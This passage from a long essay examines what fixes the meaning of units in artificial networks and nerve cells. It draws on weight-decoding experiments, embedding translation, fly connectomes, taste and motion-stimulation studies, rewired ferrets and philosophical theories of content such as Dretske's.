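In a second experiment, Lässig shuffled the 784 input units and trained a decoder to work out where in the image each one belonged from the similarities between their outgoing weights. The decoder's R², the share of the variation in the true values that its answers explained, was 0.844 for networks with standard training, 0.695 for those with dropout, and about zero for untrained ones. Lässig has no firm explanation for why dropout helped with the outputs but hurt here.

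The decoder estimated only a pixel's distance from the centre of the image. A pixel 10.5 columns to the right of the centre and 3.5 rows above it is one of eight pixels at the same distance, because changing right to left, changing above to below, or swapping the two numbers leaves the distance unchanged. Even perfect estimates of distance would therefore not distinguish left from right or top from bottom.

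Blank pixels at the edges of the images may also explain some of the success. The digits sit in the middle, so the outermost pixels are nearly always blank. If a blank pixel counts as 0, training never changes the weights leading from it, because each weight's update is multiplied by the input. Those weights keep their random starting values and don't consistently resemble any others. A decoder could learn that such inputs lie near the edge without recovering anything like a map of the image.

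### What the reference supplies

Lässig took the digit labels from five reference networks whose output order was already known, yet concludes that relational structure alone "completely determines" what each output unit of a dropout-trained network represents. Without those reference networks, the ten-by-ten table shows only which units are close together and which are far apart, not which digit each one represents. If someone had mistakenly swapped "3" and "8" when labelling the reference, the matching would have been just as close, and the two labels would have been swapped in every test network too.

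Lässig considers the objection that the method relies on an outside decoder, and replies that the method discovers a pattern instead of imposing one. A picture format is an arbitrary convention, whereas the similarities between digits recur across networks, even those with different hidden layers. References from networks with two layers of 50 units, two of 25 or one of 100 all worked well on the others. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the decoder could have found any meaning in the weights. The method still needs a labelled example, but one set of labels is then enough for many networks.

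The method also depends on prior knowledge of the network. Lässig acknowledges that the experiments measure H(I|R,C), where the context C consists of the kind of network, the data it learned from, its architecture and what the decoder is meant to identify. Matching always returns a best ordering, so a network that had learned ten kinds of clothing would also get a unit labelled "7". Lässig regards this as a practical limit, because the context can be read from the weights. A decoder could tell whether a network had learned digits or clothing with 99.8 per cent accuracy for dropout-trained networks and 84.3 per cent for the rest. A universal decoder, trained on networks of many kinds, might infer the context and then the meaning. But the existing decoder was trained on labelled examples of two datasets and could only choose between them, so it would have assigned a network trained on bird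 calls to one of the two.

The perfect score comes from ten test networks. A method that fails on one network in ten would still get all ten right about 35 per cent of the time, so the result shows at most that the method nearly always works.

Another difficulty is that rescaling a hidden ReLU unit can change the table without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose two output units read from two hidden ReLU units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). These weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0. If rescaling makes the first hidden unit's outgoing weights ten times as large, the vectors become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the similarity rises to 99/101, or about 0.98. Matching might then fail. Training doesn't usually produce such lopsided weights, which is why the method can work. But the similarities still depend partly on how training happened to distribute the sizes of the weights, as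 well as on what the units do.

### Newman's objection

Even if a future experiment removed the symmetries, tested thousands of networks and corrected for rescaling, an older objection would still apply. The mathematician Max Newman raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts and not the nature of the parts or the relations. Newman replied, and Russell conceded, that any collection with enough members has any structure we like, because we can always find some relation that fits. Learning only that the world has a certain structure therefore tells us almost nothing except how many things it contains.

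The objection applies to the digit classifier. We can pair each of ten coins with an output unit and stipulate that any two coins are related to the same degree that their units are similar. If two units have a similarity of 0.4, for example, their coins are related to degree 0.4. The coins then have exactly the same structure as the output units. If sharing a structure with the ten digits were enough to make the units stand for digits, the units would stand for the coins as well.

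The natural response is to rule out relations that someone has made up for the purpose. The cosine similarity between two units' weights exists whether or not anyone measures it. Handwritten digits also resemble some digits more than others, as a 3 looks more like an 8 than like a 1. If the units' similarities matched these resemblances, that would be a discovery, since it could have turned out false. In Lässig's untrained networks, the similarities between units did not help identify the digits.

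But then the restriction to visual resemblance excludes the coins, and that restriction isn't in the ten-by-ten table. Someone has to know that the relevant relation is the one between shapes on paper. In Lässig's experiments, the labelled reference networks provide this information. Newman's objection therefore doesn't undermine the decoding results, since they concern which of ten given digits goes with which unit. It does count against the stronger conclusion that structure alone determines content. The objection also applies to larger networks. Extra units can break a symmetry, but one can stipulate a relation over a million coins as easily as over ten. Whether a suitably restricted kind of structure could fix a unit's content is a question for structural theories of content.

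### Translating between models without matched examples

Lässig's networks are tiny, and there are few relations among ten digits. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried something similar with models that turn passages of text into vectors. Such models give passages with similar meanings similar vectors, but each model uses its own coordinates, so one model's vectors are usually meaningless in another. Learning to translate between two models is straightforward if researchers have both models' vectors for the same passages. Jha and colleagues trained a translator, called vec2vec, without such pairs, using a million passages for one model and a million different passages for the other.

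The translator has no correct answers to learn from, so it is trained to meet several indirect requirements. A translated vector should be hard to distinguish from the second model's own vectors. Translating it back should give something close to the original. Passages whose vectors were close together before translation should stay close together. When Jha and colleagues removed either of the last two requirements for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to zero.

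To test the translator, they took a new passage, translated its vector and looked for the nearest among the second model's vectors for 8,192 passages. Between models built on different base networks, the nearest vector belonged to the right passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Without translation the figure was zero. (Three of the models shared a base network, and their vectors matched almost perfectly with no translation at all, so those pairs are weaker evidence.)

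This took a lot of data. Accuracy was 1 per cent with 10,000 vectors from one of the models instead of a million, and 81 per cent with 50,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. On medical records, which differ greatly from the encyclopedia text used for training, accuracy between models with different bases ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Translation into the space of CLIP, which was trained partly on images, succeeded at most 35 per cent of the time, and it almost never succeeded for two of the five models.

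Even so, the result is much stronger than Lässig's in one respect. The arrangement of the vectors was enough to determine which vector in one model corresponded to which in the other, without any matched examples. Jha and colleagues see this as support for a strong version of the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which says that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge on a common structure, and that one can learn to translate between them without such examples.

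Interpreting the vectors still requires outside knowledge, though. The researchers can feed any text to the second model, so they know what its vectors stand for, and the translation carries that knowledge over to the first. In a test on 50 company emails, text reconstructed from the translated vectors revealed information about as many as 80 per cent of the emails for some pairs of models. If the researchers hadn't known what either model's vectors stood for, the translator could still have aligned them, but no one would have learned what they represented. The method also relies on activations instead of connections, and it aligns whole vector spaces, so it doesn't identify single units.

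Human brains seem to share structure at this level too. Lipman, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in the human visual cortex*, analysed recordings from electrodes in 19 epilepsy patients who looked at the same pictures. They tried to map one patient's activity onto another's by pairing single electrodes, by rotating the whole pattern of activity, and by applying any linear transformation to it. Rotation worked best of the three when tested on pictures not used to find the mapping. A rotation generally mixes the electrodes but preserves how similar the responses to any two pictures are, so the patients had these similarities most in common. Electrodes at neighbouring positions in two brains responded only very slightly more alike than distant ones. Unlike vec2vec, this comparison used matched examples, namely the patients' responses to the same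 pictures.

### Predicting what a fly's cells respond to

Electron microscopy has produced complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of the fruit fly's brain, but researchers have recorded from only a minority of its cell types. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, put the share of intrinsic types with recorded visual responses at less than 20 per cent in the fly's optic lobe, which processes input from the eye. If connections reveal function, researchers should be able to predict the responses of the other types, which makes the fly's brain a large-scale test of the idea.

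Seung made such predictions for three types of Dm3 cell, which nobody had reported recording from. Their strongest input comes from Tm1 cells. There is one Tm1 cell for each facet of the eye, and it was already known to respond to darkening at roughly that facet. Seung mapped which Tm1 cells connected to each Dm3 cell and found that they lay along a short line, often of three facets. For each type, the lines followed a different one of the three axes of the eye's hexagonal grid. A cell that adds up inputs along a line should respond most to a dark bar in that direction, so Seung predicted that Dm3 cells signal the orientation of edges or bars.

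*Connectomes*, a review by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), reports that recordings from living flies later confirmed this prediction. The success is striking because the function was unknown when Seung predicted it. But the wiring diagram was labelled at one end, since Seung knew where each Tm1 cell's facet was and what that cell responds to. If all the cells had been shuffled and anonymous, the same diagram would have shown rows of inputs in an abstract grid, with nothing to connect the grid to light.

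Seung was less confident about cells further along the visual pathway. A type called LC10e receives input from two types that should prefer different orientations. If it needs both inputs to activate, it may detect corners. If either is enough, it responds to lines in two directions. Which of these it does depends on the cell's threshold, which a wiring diagram doesn't include. For example, if each input is 0 or 1 and the cell adds them up, a threshold of 1.5 requires both inputs, while a threshold of 0.5 requires only one, even though the connections are identical.

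*Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025) reports mixed results from measurements of dozens of cell types in the fly's visual system. The connectome was a good guide to the orientation, direction of motion and colours that a cell preferred, but the spread of a cell's branches did not predict the size of its receptive field. A sum of a cell's inputs, weighted by connection strength, also described its responses poorly. Strong inputs tended to resemble one another and had more influence than this sum would give them. Cells with similar responses tended to have similar connections, but the reverse did not reliably hold, so a cell's connections alone may not be enough to identify it.

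One way to fill in the missing thresholds is to find values that make the circuit do its job. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a model of 45,669 cells of 64 types, connected as in the fly. The connectome fixed about 1.5 million connections up to a scale factor, which left 734 unknown numbers, such as each type's resting voltage and the strength of a single synapse between two types. They trained these numbers until the model could detect motion in film clips, without recordings of neural activity. The trained models correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to brightening or to darkening for all 32 types where the answer was known. They also identified the cells known to detect the direction of motion.

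Both the wiring and the trained values mattered. With random values in place of the trained ones, the model still predicted responses to brightening and darkening well, but not responses to direction. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (Liew et al., 2025) reports that orderly maps of preferred orientation can emerge in a simulation constrained only by the connectome. So wiring seems to determine some properties of a cell largely on its own, while others depend on details that the wiring doesn't specify.

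Even the wiring and the task together did not always determine what a cell responded to. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model from different starting values. In some, a cell type called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it responded to downward motion, and in a third group it had no preferred direction. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the first group and 5.316 for the second, a difference of less than half a per cent. All the versions had the same connections, but two types of cell that inhibit T4c behaved differently. In some versions one type responded to brightening and the other to darkening, and in others these roles were reversed.

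A simulation by the same researchers indicates that knowing which units are connected is most informative when connections are sparse. They built digit-recognising networks to stand in for the brain, then tried to reproduce each one from its connections and its task. When they knew only which units were connected, the activations of the copy and the original had a median correlation of 0.85 if a tenth of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 if four fifths did. When they also had estimates of the connections' strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Someone studying an artificial network has its exact weights and biases, and so can compute its activations. But this doesn't reveal what the activations represent, and neither would a more detailed wiring diagram.

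Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of how far a brain's wiring determines its activity. They gave a "student" network the same connections as a "teacher" but not its single-cell properties, such as thresholds and sensitivities. A longer account of the theory, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that the connections alone often did not determine the activity, even in networks that performed a specific task. Once trained to match recordings from a few of the teacher's cells, the student could predict the activity of the others.

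The number of recordings needed depended on the number of independent patterns in the network's activity, not on the network's size, so a large circuit whose cells mostly rise and fall together might need only a few. In a small example, once an experimenter knows that T4c prefers upward motion and rules out the models that disagree, the remaining models are also right about the two cell types that inhibit it. Without the connectome, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar could not infer the activity of unrecorded cells at all.

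## Experiments on nerve cells

A wiring diagram can help predict what a nerve cell's activity stands for. Physiologists can also test this in living animals by changing what drives a cell or where its signals go and watching how behaviour changes. The idea behind these tests goes back at least to 1835, when the physiologist Johannes Müller proposed the law of specific nerve energies, which says that the kind of sensation depends on which nerve carries the signal, whatever set it off. Pressure on the eyeball produces flashes of light because it excites cells in the retina, whose signals go to the visual parts of the brain. Electricity can produce light, a buzzing sound, a smell, a taste or pain, depending on which nerve it reaches.

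Müller thought that each nerve carried its own form of energy. Edgar Adrian later showed that all nerve cells carry the same kind of electrical pulse, so the difference between nerves has to come from where the pulses go. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Space code principle* gives a modern version of the idea, in which a cell's activity shows whether some information is present and its location in the network determines what that information is about.

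Physiologists call a pathway a labelled line if the rest of the nervous system always interprets activity in it the same way, whatever caused the activity. Only its destination distinguishes it from other lines.

In 1945, Roger Sperry changed which side of the brain received each eye's signals. In the amphibians he studied, the optic nerve from each eye normally runs entirely to the opposite side of the brain. Sperry cut the nerves and made them regrow to the same side. Before the operation, an animal would move left to get away from a large object approaching from the right. Afterwards it moved right, towards the object. The signals still came from the same eye, but they now went to the part of the brain that used to receive the other eye's signals, and the animal behaved as if the object were on its left.

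### New receptors in taste cells

The opposite experiment changes what activates a cell but not where the cell sends its signals. Mammals have separate taste cells for sweet and bitter substances. Each cell carries receptors, proteins that activate the cell when a particular substance binds to them. In work published in 2003 and 2005, researchers bred mice with a new receptor in either the sweet cells or the bitter cells.

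Researchers gave mice a modified opioid receptor that responds to spiradoline, a synthetic drug that mice normally can't taste. Mice with the receptor in their sweet-sensing cells were strongly attracted to the drug, while mice with it in their bitter-sensing cells strongly avoided it. Ordinary mice were indifferent, even at 100 times the concentration that the second group avoided. The researchers then tried a human receptor for a family of plant compounds that are bitter to people but nearly tasteless to mice. Mice with this receptor in their bitter-sensing cells avoided one of the compounds, while those with it in their sweet-sensing cells strongly preferred the compound to plain water.

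These mice are a biological counterpart of the smoke-and-rain unit with outgoing weights of +1.5 and −1.5. A researcher who recorded from the altered cells and tested only spiradoline would have called both types spiradoline detectors, but activity in one type made the mouse drink and activity in the other made it stop. The meaning of a cell's activity for the mouse depended on the cell's outgoing connections, which the new receptor did not change.

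Mice are also attracted to umami, the savoury taste of glutamate, so their preference for drinking a substance doesn't by itself show that it tastes sweet to them. The experiments show that the type of cell determined whether the mice treated the new substances as good or bad to drink.

The bitter cells also show how much a description can depend on whether it covers triggers or effects. Mice have about 30 bitter receptors. To find out how these are distributed across cells, the researchers used mice that couldn't taste anything bitter because they lacked a signalling protein. They restored the protein only in cells that carried one particular bitter receptor, then repeated this in other mice with two other receptors. Each time, the mice regained their normal aversion to a wide range of chemically different substances. Each bitter cell must therefore carry most of the receptors, so its activity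 doesn't reveal which substance is present. A list of its triggers would look like that of a polysemantic unit, but they all have the same effect, which is to make the mouse avoid the substance.

In one group of mice, the researchers switched the protein on only in adulthood, and bitter taste was still normal. The connections that link bitter cells to avoidance had therefore formed without any bitter signals passing through them.

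### Stimulating motion cells in monkeys

Taste cells feed fairly directly into a simple choice of whether to drink, whereas a cell in the cortex sends signals to many places and can contribute to many decisions. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments on area MT, where more than 90 per cent of cells respond selectively to the direction of motion. Neighbouring cells tend to respond most strongly to the same direction, so a weak current from an electrode can excite a cluster of cells tuned to similar directions.

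A monkey watched a patch of dots, some of which moved together in one direction while the rest moved randomly. It reported the shared direction by looking at one of two lights, and got a drink if it was right. The shared direction was either the one that the cells near the electrode responded to most strongly or the opposite one. On a random half of the trials, the experimenters applied a 10-microampere current while the dots were visible.

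They applied the current at 62 sites in three monkeys. It changed the monkey's choices significantly at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it made the monkey choose the cells' preferred direction more often. At one site the effect was equivalent to moving an extra 7.7 per cent of the dots in that direction, and at another to moving an extra 20.1 per cent. In one monkey, two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferences, and the current pushed its choices in opposite directions. The pulses were the same everywhere and carried no information about motion, so the change in judgement depended on which cells they excited.

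The current probably affected the monkey's judgement of the dots, rather than just nudging its eyes towards one of the lights, because the positions of the lights varied widely between experiments and had no fixed relation to any direction of motion. The current also had little or no effect when the dots were outside the part of the visual field to which the stimulated cells responded.

Newsome and colleagues also recorded from 60 cells during the task, to see whether a single cell carried enough information to do it. They imagined an observer who compares the cell's spikes with those of a partner cell that prefers the opposite direction, and picks the direction preferred by whichever cell fires more. For 76 per cent of the cells, this observer needed a proportion of coherent dots within a factor of two of what the monkey needed. This shows only that the information was usable, and the evidence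 that the monkey used it comes from the experiment with electric current.

After experimenters destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT, a monkey needed three to eight times as many coherent dots to judge motion in the affected half of its visual field, although it could judge stationary patterns as well as before. It recovered completely within a week of daily practice. Destroying all of MT on one side caused a lasting deficit, though it was smaller after the first week. Other parts of the brain can make up for a loss, as other parts of a language model can for the six units behind "an".

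A cell's preferred direction also doesn't show how much the cell influences the monkey's choice. A 2004 follow-up, *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, tested 102 sites in three monkeys. The effect of the current on judgements of direction depended on how strongly the cells at a site were tuned to depth, although the monkeys were not asked to judge depth. Because the monkeys could choose only between two directions, neither experiment could show what else the activity might contribute to.

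### Cells that adapt and later stages that may not

A cell can also change its response to the same stimulus without an experimenter's intervention. Cells can fire only within a limited range of rates, while the strength of stimuli varies by orders of magnitude. *Population adaptation in efficient balanced networks* describes how sensory cells compensate by adjusting their sensitivity based on recent inputs. As a result, the same firing rate can correspond to different stimuli a minute apart. This changes what the animal perceives only if later stages don't adjust as well.

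After someone has watched a waterfall for a while, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards. Seriès, Stocker and Simoncelli (2009), in *Is the homunculus 'aware' of sensory adaptation?*, modelled such after-effects with an encoder, which turns a stimulus into the activity of many cells, and a decoder, which turns that activity into an estimate of the stimulus. Adaptation changes the encoder. An "aware" decoder adjusts for this change, while an "unaware" one picks the stimulus that would most probably have caused the activity if the cells had not adapted.

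A simple case with two touch cells shows how an unaware decoder goes wrong. One cell responds most to a touch 30 millimetres along the arm and the other to a touch at 40. Each has a maximum response of 10, which falls by 1 for every millimetre between the touch and the cell's preferred spot. A touch at 35 millimetres produces a response of 5 in both cells. The decoder works out the location from the second cell's share of the total:

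location = 30 + 10 × (second response) / (sum of both responses)

This gives 30 + 10 × 5/10 = 35, which is correct. Suppose a long vibration at 30 millimetres has halved the first cell's responses. The same touch now produces responses of 2.5 and 5, so the formula gives 30 + 10 × 5/7.5 = 36.7, and the touch seems farther from the vibrated spot than it is. A decoder that corrected for the adaptation would double the first cell's response before using the formula and get 35 again. *An Adaptation-Induced Repulsion Illusion in Tactile Spatial Perception* (2017) explains a real illusion of touch in much the same way, using a larger population of cells and assuming that the brain does not correct for their adaptation.

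Seriès and colleagues found that a decoder unaware of adaptation made predictions consistent with people's judgements of contrast and direction of motion. If this is right, a cell's meaning to later stages stays fixed for a while after its responses have changed. But the evidence is indirect, because they simulated the adapted cells, assuming that adaptation only scales responses up or down. They also acknowledge that they could not uniquely identify the source of the decoder's bias.

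Research on attention supports the same conclusion. *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability* describes how Ruff and Cohen estimated the weights linking the activity of a monkey's cells to its decisions, both when the monkey was attending to a stimulus and when it was not, and then swapped the two sets of weights. The activity recorded during attention gave better results even with the weights from the other condition. Attention therefore seems to have changed the cells' activity to suit a fixed readout, although it may have changed the weights as well.

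However, later stages of processing do not always preserve the bias that adaptation causes in earlier cells. In *Attractive serial dependence overcomes repulsive neuronal adaptation* (2022), people judged the orientation of one pattern after another during brain scans. Activity in the visual cortex was biased away from the previous orientation, as adaptation would predict, but people's answers were biased towards it. An unaware decoder, which does not correct for adaptation, would on its own have biased the answers away from it. Some later stage must have corrected for the adaptation or added its own bias, so one can't assume that the brain uses the same readout for every task.

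### Ferrets with rewired hearing

Adaptation lasts for seconds or minutes, but researchers have also used ferrets to study what happens when a brain area receives the wrong kind of signal from birth. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery. In a newborn animal, researchers destroy part of the midbrain where fibres from the eye normally end. They also cut the fibres that carry signals from the ear to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, and the auditory cortex receives signals about light.

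The rewiring changed how the auditory cortex developed. Cells in the primary visual cortex form an orderly map, in which groups of neighbouring cells prefer edges at the same angle. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found a map of this kind in the rewired auditory cortex. The sideways connections within the area had also come to resemble those of the visual cortex, although the surgeons had not touched the cortex.

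Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, rewired only one half of each ferret's brain to find out how the animals responded to light that arrived through the auditory pathway. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the test in plain terms. The researchers trained the ferrets to go left when they saw a light on the normal side and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light on the rewired side. The ferrets went left, although they should have gone right if activity in the auditory pathway always counted as sound.

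A few surviving fibres in the normal visual pathway could have explained this, so the researchers checked with lesions. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that destroying the visual thalamus on the rewired side made no significant difference to the ferrets' performance. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals largely stopped responding to the light as a light but still responded to sounds.

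This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the auditory cortex is a labelled line for sound. But the experiment did not hold the cells' targets fixed, so it doesn't show that their meaning changed while their targets stayed the same. The animals grew up with the altered input, the connections within the area changed, and later stages had months to adjust to the new signals. In the mice with new taste receptors, by contrast, the route from bitter cells to avoidance had formed without any bitter signals, so it was already in place when a new substance began to activate the cells.

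The old auditory pathway also kept some influence. In later work, rewired animals learned about a visual cue differently when the signals travelled through that pathway. The auditory thalamus also kept its characteristic pattern of gene activity after researchers removed its normal input.

Makin and Krakauer argue that researchers have drawn too strong a conclusion from the ferret experiments. They reserve the word "reorganisation" for cases where an area receives a new input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and affects behaviour by doing so. The rewired cortex had a map of edge angles, but the behavioural test only required the animals to detect a light, and nobody had shown that they used the map. The auditory cortex already detects signals without rewiring. The original researchers similarly suggested that the primary sensory areas perform much the same operations on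 whatever input reaches them.

On that reading, the rewired cells performed the same operation as before, but on signals from the eye. This change would still matter for labeling the cells, because their activity would now represent something about light. Mind Hacks concludes that the ferrets experienced the light as visual. The test supports the weaker claim that they treated it more like a light on their other side than like a sound.

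### Body maps after an amputation

Cells in adult brains seem less able to change their roles. The primary somatosensory cortex contains a map of the body, with the hand region near the face region. In experiments on monkeys, researchers cut the nerves from an arm or studied animals after an amputation, and found that the hand region had begun to respond to touch on the face. Brain scans of people who had lost an arm appeared to show the same change. Many neuroscientists concluded that the face had taken over the hand region.

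Those scans compared people who had lost an arm with people who had not, so they could not show what any one person's map had looked like before the amputation. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) followed three adults whose operations were planned. The researchers scanned each person twice before the amputation and for six months, 18 months or five years after it, and compared the changes over the first six months with those in 16 people with both arms. During the scans, the participants moved their lips and the fingers of the affected hand. After the operation, they tried to move the fingers of the phantom hand, which all three could still feel.

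The hand and lip maps stayed almost the same. Schone and colleagues trained a classifier on the scans from before the operation to identify which finger a person was moving, then tested it on movements of the phantom fingers at the last scan. It was right about 90 per cent of the time for two people and 67 per cent for the third, whose control of the hand had been poor before the operation. All three results were well above chance. Lip movements produced no more activity in the hand region than expected from the comparison group. Another 26 people, who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier, had similar maps.

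Schone and colleagues attribute the earlier conclusion to how researchers had drawn the maps. The earlier researchers had stimulated or moved the remaining body parts and labelled each patch of cortex with the part that produced the strongest response. A patch that responds strongly to the missing hand and weakly to the face will get the label "face" if nobody tests the hand. Automatic descriptions of language-model features can be wrong for the same reason when the dataset lacks the kind of text that most activates the feature.

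The study followed only three people, and a brain scan can't show whether individual cells changed. Other researchers have found remapping in people who lost a limb as children. The hand region kept its role after the operation cut off signals from the hand, but it still had other inputs. Schone and colleagues suggest that signals from elsewhere in the brain, such as those that accompany commands to move, keep the map in place.

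Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment that tracked single cells in mice. Each whisker has its own small patch of cortex, though some cells in a patch also respond to neighbouring whiskers. Researchers destroyed the patch for one whisker to see whether nearby cells would take over its work. Cells that already responded to that whisker came to respond more strongly, but only after the researchers had plucked out all the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on it. They found no increase in the number of cells responding to the whisker. Averaged over the whole area, the change might have looked like cells switching to a new whisker, but it came from a minority that already responded to it.

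### When the type of cell matters

A nerve cell's inputs and targets do not fully explain its role in a circuit. Rodolfo Llinás argued in 1988 that cells also differ in their own electrical properties, which help to determine what a circuit does. Llinás (2014), in *Intrinsic electrical properties of mammalian neurons and CNS function*, states the principle known as "Llinás's law": "Neuronal types are not interchangeable." A cell of one type cannot do the job of another, even if the two have identical connections and release the same chemical messengers. Some summaries reverse the law, claiming that a cell's function depends on its connections instead of its own properties, so that a cell from a visual circuit could serve in an auditory one if someone rearranged its inputs and outputs.

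His examples include cells of the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem. These cells can fire because other cells inhibit them, whereas a simple model of a nerve cell would stay quiet. An olive cell has a type of calcium channel that normally can't open at the cell's resting voltage of about −65 millivolts. Inhibition lowers the voltage, which makes the channel able to open. When the voltage returns to its resting level, the channel opens and can set off a spike. The sequence may then repeat, so the cell can keep up a rhythm by itself, at about 10 cycles a second when its voltage is low and about 4 when it is higher. An input strong enough to make the cell spike resets the rhythm to the same point, no matter when in the cycle it arrives.

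If a cell without this channel took over an olive cell's connections, it would receive the same inhibition but send nothing on afterwards. Its targets would receive different input, so they could not respond to its activity in the same way. Differences between cells of the same type can also matter. TU Austria reports on a study of the mouse retina in which the light sensitivity of some cell types differed between the upper and lower parts of the visual field. A cell that works well in one place could be useless in another because of small differences in anatomy.

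Llinás's point limits what connections can explain but doesn't make them less important. Knowing that a cell fires after inhibition isn't enough to work out what the inhibition signals or what the spike will cause. Llinás describes a network's activity as the joint result of the signals between cells and the properties of each cell.

### From nerve cells to artificial units

The findings of the taste experiments apply almost exactly to artificial networks. A network's weights are usually fixed after training, and later units respond to an activation in the same way whatever caused it. If someone replaced the smoke sensor in the earlier example with a steam sensor, steam without rain would help open the windows, because the later unit receives no other information about what caused the activation.

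Electrical stimulation corresponds to steering, but steering is more precise. An experimenter can set one artificial unit to an exact value and leave the rest alone, whereas a current excites a cluster of cells and may spread to others through their connections. Both methods share a weakness, which is that they can produce patterns of activity that no natural input would.

In a network with fixed weights, an artificial unit gives the same output every time it receives the same inputs. The unaware decoder's error can still occur when someone changes part of the network. By the rescaling rule described earlier, halving a ReLU unit's activation makes no difference if its outgoing weights are doubled. But if the outgoing weights stay the same, halving the smoke-and-rain unit's activation reduces its contribution from 1.5 to 0.75, and the next unit responds as if there were less smoke. Retraining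 an early layer without retraining the later ones could have a similar effect.

The ferret experiments are relevant to networks that are still learning. Feeding pictures into a finished speech-recognition network would not turn its units into edge detectors, because its weights no longer change. Further training on pictures could change both the units' tuning and their outgoing weights, so a label established before that training needs to be checked again afterwards.

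Llinás's principle mostly doesn't apply within an artificial layer, because all the units normally use the same function f. Two units can therefore trade places without changing the network's output, as long as they take their weights and biases with them. Suppose instead that one unit used ReLU(z) and its neighbour used ReLU(−z), a crude imitation of a cell that fires after inhibition. If the sum z were −1 for both, the first would output 0 and the second 1. If the two exchanged all their connections but kept their own functions, the network's output would generally change. The function also matters when researchers compare units from different models, since a slightly negative sum gives zero with a ReLU but not with a Swish gate.

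## Philosophical accounts of what fixes a unit's content

When an altered sweet-sensing cell in the taste experiments responds to spiradoline, it may be wrongly signalling sugar, or correctly signalling that either sugar or spiradoline is present. Both descriptions fit everything the researchers measured, so choosing between them requires an account of what makes a cell's activity about one thing and not another. Philosophers have compared such accounts for decades by asking what a frog's visual system represents when the frog snaps at a fly.

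### Flies, food and moving specks

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from fibres in the frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of its eye. They named one type of fibre the convexity detector, though they were tempted to call such fibres "bug perceivers". It fired when a small dark object entered its part of the visual field, but did not respond to the straight edges of large objects or to changes in overall lighting. When the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye, the fibre did not fire. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

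The frog itself jumps at any small thing that moves like an insect or a worm, including a bit of dangling meat, and will starve among food that doesn't move. Suppose it snaps at a rolling pellet. If the firing means "fly" or "food", the cell has made a mistake. If it means "small, dark, moving thing", the cell is right, although the frog gets nothing to eat. The cell's activity and connections are the same on all three readings. (Philosophers usually discuss a state of the frog's whole visual system instead of a single fibre, but the problem is the same.)

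### What causes the firing

The simplest account holds that a state represents whatever causes it. No response can then be a mistake, just as none could when correlation was the standard for the fusiform face area. If a pellet triggers the cell, the cell's content becomes "fly or pellet". The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) illustrates it with a horse that, in poor light, sets off the brain activity that dogs normally cause. Something other than the list of causes has to explain why that activity represents a dog.

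Fred Dretske's informational account starts from a stricter relation, in which a state indicates a condition if the condition has a probability of one, given the state and certain background conditions. Suppose the frog's cell fires at every small dark moving thing in a pond and at nothing else, and 95% of these things are insects. The firing then indicates a small dark moving thing but not an insect, because the probability of an insect is only 0.95.

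A state cannot indicate something false, so Dretske had to explain how a state can misrepresent. He proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it gets this function when evolution or learning selects it for that job. A state can fail to perform its function, just as a heart can. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) similarly distinguishes information, which is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history and is always true, from representation, which depends on what the thing is meant to represent and can be false.

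A state's function is hard to determine, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with one of Dretske's own examples, ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet can draw them upward, which kills them. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The frog raises the same problem if seeing a moving speck is its only means of finding flies, because evolution could not have selected a cell for indicating flies without also selecting it for indicating specks.

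Dretske replied in 1986 that only creatures that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing have states with definite content. If a frog could learn to recognise flies by their buzzing, and later by other signs, its state would not indicate any fixed list of sights and sounds, and only the fly would be common to every case. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is eventually complete. The requirement would also rule out definite content in any innate perception, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content.

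Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that accounts based on an animal's past always struggle to combine definite content with the possibility of error. He instead bases content on the animal's ability to notice, from failed predictions, that it has misrepresented something. By that standard, if a frog kept snapping at pellets without ever adjusting, we would have little reason to say that its cell meant "fly".

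### What the frog needs and what it can see

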